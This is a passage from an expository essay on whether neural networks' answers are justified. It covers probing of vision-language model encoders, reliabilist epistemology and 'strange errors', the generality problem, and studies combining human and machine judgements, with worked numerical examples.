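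This loss can also make a model look robust. When the researchers added noise, blur and snow to photographs of common objects, the accuracy of the probe on BLIP-2's encoder fell from 98.0 to 95.2 percent. The accuracy of the model's answers in words stayed at about 38 percent, because the model had made little use of the image even before the photographs were altered.

For spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another, the pattern was reversed. A probe on the encoder of the larger LLaVA-1.5 was right 50.5 percent of the time, while the model's answer in words was right 74.0 percent. Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder for losing the arrangement of objects. But the decoder gets its visual information only through the encoder, and a text-only language model scored no better than guessing on these questions, so the encoder's output must have contained the information in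 some form. The probe may have missed it because the researchers first averaged the numbers from all parts of the image, which removes much of the information about where things are.

A successful probe shows that information is present in an easily readable form, but the information may still be present when a probe fails. Neither result shows whether the model uses it. Replacing internal states, as Zhou and colleagues did, gives better evidence of whether it does.

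The word "perceive" is even more ambiguous for vision-language models than for image classifiers, because one part of a model can hold information that does not guide the answer. Naming the part of the model and the evidence is clearer, for example that a probe can read the breed from LLaVA's encoder but the decoder rarely uses it to answer.

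## Whether a good error rate is enough when the errors are strange

Nobody can check every step of a large network's calculation, so people who rely on one usually do so because of its record on earlier cases. According to reliabilism, a theory in philosophy, a good record can be enough, because a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true.

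The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the best-known version of reliabilism to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. Perception, memory and good reasoning justify beliefs, while wishful thinking does not, and Goldman proposed that this is because the first three lead to the truth more often. The theory doesn't give an exact success rate for justification, but the rate must be well above 50 percent and can be below 100.

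Suppose an expert and an excited novice both see a bird and believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert's belief is justified because it comes from matching the bird to stored memories, which usually works, while the novice is only guessing. The expert doesn't have to be able to explain how the matching works, and by the same reasoning we don't have to understand a network to be justified in believing its answers.

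### Roger and the hippopotamus

The philosopher Paul Humphreys accepted a form of reliabilism for computers but argued that a success rate is not enough for neural networks. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, retell his example of Roger, who identifies photographs of cubes and is nearly always right. When he is wrong, he may call a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such an answer should make us doubt that Roger's other beliefs about cubes are justified, even though it barely changes his error rate.

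Rathkopf and Heinrichs explain why we learn more from a person's error rate than from a network's. We know roughly what human mistakes are like, because we make them ourselves. A tired radiologist might miss a small tumour but would not mistake a brain for a kneecap. We have no such knowledge about networks, so we have to examine their errors as well as count them.

They call an error strange if it results from a change to the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and if it would strike people as radically wrong once they knew the right answer. Nobody has to cause such errors deliberately. Researchers built a collection called ImageNet-A from hand-picked photographs that networks get badly wrong. In medicine, a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions might report meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of some obscure pattern in the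 scan.

A strange error usually suggests brittleness, because a change that people consider irrelevant normally leaves enough information to do the task. But an isolated error is not a large loss of performance, so a network can make strange errors without being brittle overall.

### The oncologist and the system

Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who judges that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, while a medical AI system classifies the patient as ineligible. The oncologist was right in 950 of 1,000 earlier cases and the system in 990. A reliabilist who considers only these figures must conclude that the system's answer is better justified, a conclusion Rathkopf and Heinrichs reject.

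The figures are weaker evidence for the system's answer than they seem. When two observers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. If the oncologist and the system had never been wrong about the same patient, they would have disagreed on 60 patients, and the system would have been right about 50 of them, or 83 percent. Any shared errors would raise that percentage, so the record justifies at least 83 percent confidence in the system's answer here, but not necessarily 99 percent.

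The errors may also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the oncologist errs mostly on borderline patients, for whom either decision does limited harm, while the system errs on patients for whom the wrong decision is dangerous. The harm figures below are invented.

| | Errors in 1,000 cases | Cost of each error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| System | 10 | 10 | 100 |

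The system makes a fifth as many errors as people do but causes twice as much harm in total. The totals would be equal if each of its errors did five times as much harm as a human error.

This is a good reason not to let the system decide alone, but it does not show that its answers are less justified as beliefs. If a mushroom is 99 percent certain to be edible, believing that it is edible is well justified, but eating it is still a bad idea. A reliabilist can accept this weighing of harms and still say that the system's answer is more likely to be true.

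The example also isn't a clear case of a strange error. Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that a mistake can be radical when there are only two possible answers. Roger's mistake is shocking because "hippopotamus" is so far from "cube". A yes-or-no question has no answer that far from the truth.

### Counting severity

A reliabilist can reply that severity is measurable too. If p_k is the share of cases in which a system makes an error of type k, and c_k is the cost of that error, the average cost per case is

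Σ_k p_k c_k

Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that the justification a network provides cannot be accurately quantified. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that an error count leaves something out.

Humphreys himself suggested a way to measure strangeness. Scientists' judgements of similarity would determine the distance between any two answers, so that "elephant" would be close to "hippopotamus" and "cube" far from both. A model would count as reliable only if, for every input x,

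distance(g(x), correct answer) ≤ δ

where g(x) is the model's answer and δ is a limit that the scientists agree on.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that no finite set of tests can show that a model stays within the limit for every input. Even if a model makes no strange errors in 1,000 test cases, its true rate could plausibly be 3 in 1,000, since a model with that rate would make none in such a test about 5 percent of the time. They also object that the rule could exclude a very accurate model with a few strange errors in favour of a less accurate one with none.

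An average cost avoids the second objection because it weighs rare strange errors against frequent ordinary ones. But it is hard to estimate when it depends on very rare errors. Suppose the system in the table also makes one error of cost 1,000 in every 10,000 cases. That error doubles the system's average cost, but a test of 1,000 cases would miss it about nine times in ten.

### Reliability for narrower kinds of case

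Another reply is that a system can be reliable for some kinds of case and not for others. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of a face-recognition program that works well until people start wearing masks. Durán recommends suspending our judgement that the program is reliable until people stop wearing masks or the developers adapt it. We similarly stop relying on our own eyesight in fog.

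In an invented version of the medical case, 940 of the 1,000 scans come from a new scanner and 60 from an old one. The system is right about 938 of the scans from the new scanner (99.8 percent) and 52 of those from the old one (87 percent). The oncologist is right 95 percent of the time on both. If the hospital follows the system on scans from the new scanner and the oncologist on the rest, it can expect about 5 errors, compared with 10 if it always follows the system.

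Every case belongs to many kinds, which creates what philosophers call the generality problem. PhilPapers' *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The process that produced the belief can be described as vision, as vision in favourable conditions, or as vision in favourable conditions at that exact place and time. Each description may have a different success rate, so reliabilists need to specify which one determines whether the belief is justified.

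Choosing the most specific kind does not work, because the hospital could keep dividing the old scans, by the patient's age, then by the day of the week, until each group contained one patient. The system's success rate in that group would be 100 percent if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so calling the system reliable would only mean that its answer was right. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves a related result, that one proposal for choosing kinds statistically either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same thing as truth.

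The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman require a solution to the generality problem to be principled, to fit our judgements about which beliefs are justified, and to stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. They doubt that any solution can do all three. A hospital needs less than this, and can restrict itself to kinds of case that staff can recognise before they know the right answer and that have enough past examples for a stable success rate. This rules out groups of one patient but still leaves many kinds.

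Strange errors are a problem even for this practical rule. By definition, they follow changes that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, so staff may be unable to tell that a scan is of the dangerous kind. They would need software to detect the change.

### Whether strangeness matters in itself

Roger's mistake makes us wonder whether he knows what a cube is. If he doesn't, even his correct answers seem to come from some trick that happens to work. An older objection to reliabilism, by Laurence BonJour, relies on a similar intuition. In his example, Norman is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified although a reliable process produced it.

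The user of a tested network is in a better position than Norman, because the tests are evidence that the network is reliable. It then matters less whether the network understands cubes than whether it will keep performing as well as it did in the tests.

A strange error is a reason to doubt that a system's good error rate will hold on new cases. Suppose Roger usually labels photographs correctly but sometimes answers "hippopotamus" when there is no hippopotamus. If we discover that he does this only when a photograph has a red tint, his error is still absurd, but we can ignore his answers on red-tinted photographs and trust the others. An ordinary-looking error with no known cause would be more worrying. This suggests that strangeness matters mainly as a sign that we don't know what a system's answers depend on, and so don't know in which cases its past error rate will hold.

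Durán warns that withdrawing trust after a single serious error may do more harm than good, since every algorithm makes some errors. That seems right if users can find the cause and avoid the conditions that trigger it. Durán also proposes rerunning a program to check whether an error was a random fault, in which case the program would still be reliable. Rerunning helps little with a standard image classifier, which normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same file.

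Strange errors can be easier to catch than plausible ones if someone checks the answers. A person who can see the photograph will notice that a cube has been labelled a hippopotamus, but a person reading a speech recogniser's transcript may miss a sentence that is fluent but wrong. Strangeness doesn't help when the person checking doesn't know the right answer, since a doctor who hasn't yet found the brain tumour may see nothing odd about a diagnosis of meningitis.

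### Which errors are easier to foresee

Errors caused by a difference in input are often easier to foresee than errors caused by brittleness. Durán describes NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were recorded under her name. The mistake looks absurd to anyone who knows about the pets, but the program didn't have this information. Someone who examined the records could have predicted the same problem for other pet owners without knowing how the program calculated its scores.

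Brittleness depends on which features a network has learned, and these are rarely obvious from its input. Funke and colleagues trained a network to recognise closed shapes. It still worked well when the shapes had more edges but failed when the lines changed colour. Nobody had a good way to predict this before the tests, but once they had the results, users could avoid coloured lines even though the cause was still unknown. Users can therefore foresee brittleness to changes that someone has tested.

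Knowing about an input difference isn't always enough either. We may know that an image file can contain changes too faint for a screen to display, but we can't tell from this which files have been altered or what wrong label a network will give them.

Ordinary software can also fail suddenly after a good record, but engineers can inspect its code. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation module that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the space the program had reserved to store it, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Durán notes that a formal check would have found the fault. A trained network has no comparable line of code that specifies which features it will use.

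Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that strange errors will be practically impossible to anticipate until researchers have a theory of processing artefacts, such as the one Buckner calls for. The HLRS blog post *The strangest error* argues that such a theory is impossible, because only the trained network picks out exactly the patterns involved and no other method can be expected to predict them. This may be true of individual errors, but users would still benefit from knowing the conditions in which errors are more common, as they do with masks.

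Some harm will remain that no particular person could have foreseen. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore recommend ways to compensate victims that don't depend on finding someone to blame. They still think developers and hospitals have a responsibility to plan for strange errors in general and to tell patients about them.

### Combining human and network judgements

Low error consistency between a person and a network is valuable if the network is to provide a second opinion, because each can help to catch the other's errors. Suppose the oncologist and the system make their errors independently. Both will be wrong about the same patient only once in 2,000 cases (0.05 × 0.01). In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 59 times, and a second specialist could review those patients. The disagreements would include, on average, 9.5 of the system's 10 errors. If the oncologist instead made the same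 mistake on all 10 of those patients, the disagreements would include none of the system's errors.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this idea on noisy images. They applied four strengths of phase noise to 1,200 photographs, which gave 4,800 images in 16 categories. 145 people made 28,997 judgements and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five standard networks classified the same images after different amounts of further training on noisy pictures.

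The researchers then combined the judgements of two people, two networks, or a person and a network. Their statistical method used images with known labels to estimate how much weight to give each pair member's answer and confidence, and then calculated the most probable label for new images. It also estimated the correlation between the pair's underlying scores for the labels, which was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks.

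Their model shows why a lower correlation helps. Let s be the strength of an observer's signal, meaning how far the score for the right label tends to stand above the others, relative to the noise in the scores. For two equally good partners with correlation ρ, the combined strength is

s √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Adding a second person with a correlation of 0.7 strengthens the signal by about 8 percent, while adding an equally good network with a correlation of 0.4 strengthens it by about 20 percent. A partner with a correlation of 1 would add nothing.

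Mixed pairs were generally more accurate than pairs of the same kind, but AlexNet was so much less accurate than people that adding it to a person sometimes helped less than adding another person. In 320 comparisons, Steyvers and colleagues found that a mixed pair beat both two people and two networks only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. Their formula for unequal partners implies that, with the correlations above, a mixed pair still beats two people if the network's signal is 80 percent as strong as a person's, but not if it is 70 percent as strong.

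The table shows the accuracy of mixed pairs, averaged over the five networks, when the method used different information.

| Information used | Weakest noise (%) | Second level (%) | Third level (%) | Strongest noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 89.5 | 85.8 | 76.9 | 63.6 |
| Answers and the person's confidence | 90.3 | 87.6 | 81.5 | 68.6 |
| Answers and the network's confidence | 92.5 | 89.5 | 83.0 | 70.7 |
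| Answers and both kinds of confidence | 92.7 | 89.9 | 84.1 | 72.2 |
| All of these, with corrections for errors typical of each category | 93.3 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 74.8 |

Confidence helped most under strong noise, when the partners were more often wrong. But networks can be extremely confident in wrong answers about fooling images and adversarial images. A method that gives confident answers more weight could therefore choose the network's strange answer even when the person is right. Steyvers and colleagues used only ordinary noise, so their results don't show how well the combination would work when the network makes such errors.

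### When a person still helps

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same images with a simpler method that can combine any number of partners. Under the strongest noise, most of the networks were more accurate than people, but adding a person still improved every team of one or two networks.

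The researchers also tested language models on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. The task was to tell the genuine abstract in each pair from a version with altered results. Three Llama 2 models did slightly better than human experts, but adding an expert improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers ignored how confident each member was, teams with a person were no longer reliably better. In the image task, ignoring confidence made no difference to mixed teams, because the networks were so often highly confident that their confidence was uninformative.

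Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest language models because a much better partner might leave a person with nothing to add. The Llama 2 models they used date from 2023, so the experiment does not show that an expert would improve the leading models of late 2026 on this task.

People also can't correct every kind of error. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The test included 363 pairs that two face-recognition systems had judged wrongly when their scores were averaged, and 180 that they had judged correctly. The three people who judged each pair agreed moderately well on the pairs the systems got right, but no better than chance on the pairs the systems got wrong. People also corrected errors made by only one system more easily than errors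 made by both. Some of the shared errors probably came from photographs that are hard for anyone, and a single human reviewer is a weak safeguard against such errors.

In the experiments by Steyvers and Yáñez, each partner worked alone, and a statistical method then combined their answers. In practice, a doctor often sees the system's answer and decides how much to trust it. In the mathematical model of this situation that Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) present in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the system's advice helps to the extent that it adds information the person lacks, but it can do harm if the person treats it as independent when both rely on the same evidence.

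Suppose a tumour is as likely as not before a scan, and a doctor and a system each conclude from the same blurry scan that the odds of a tumour are 4 to 1. If their evidence were independent, their agreement would raise the odds to 16 to 1. If they both relied on the same shadow, the odds would still be 4 to 1, and a doctor who treated the system's agreement as new evidence would be far too confident.
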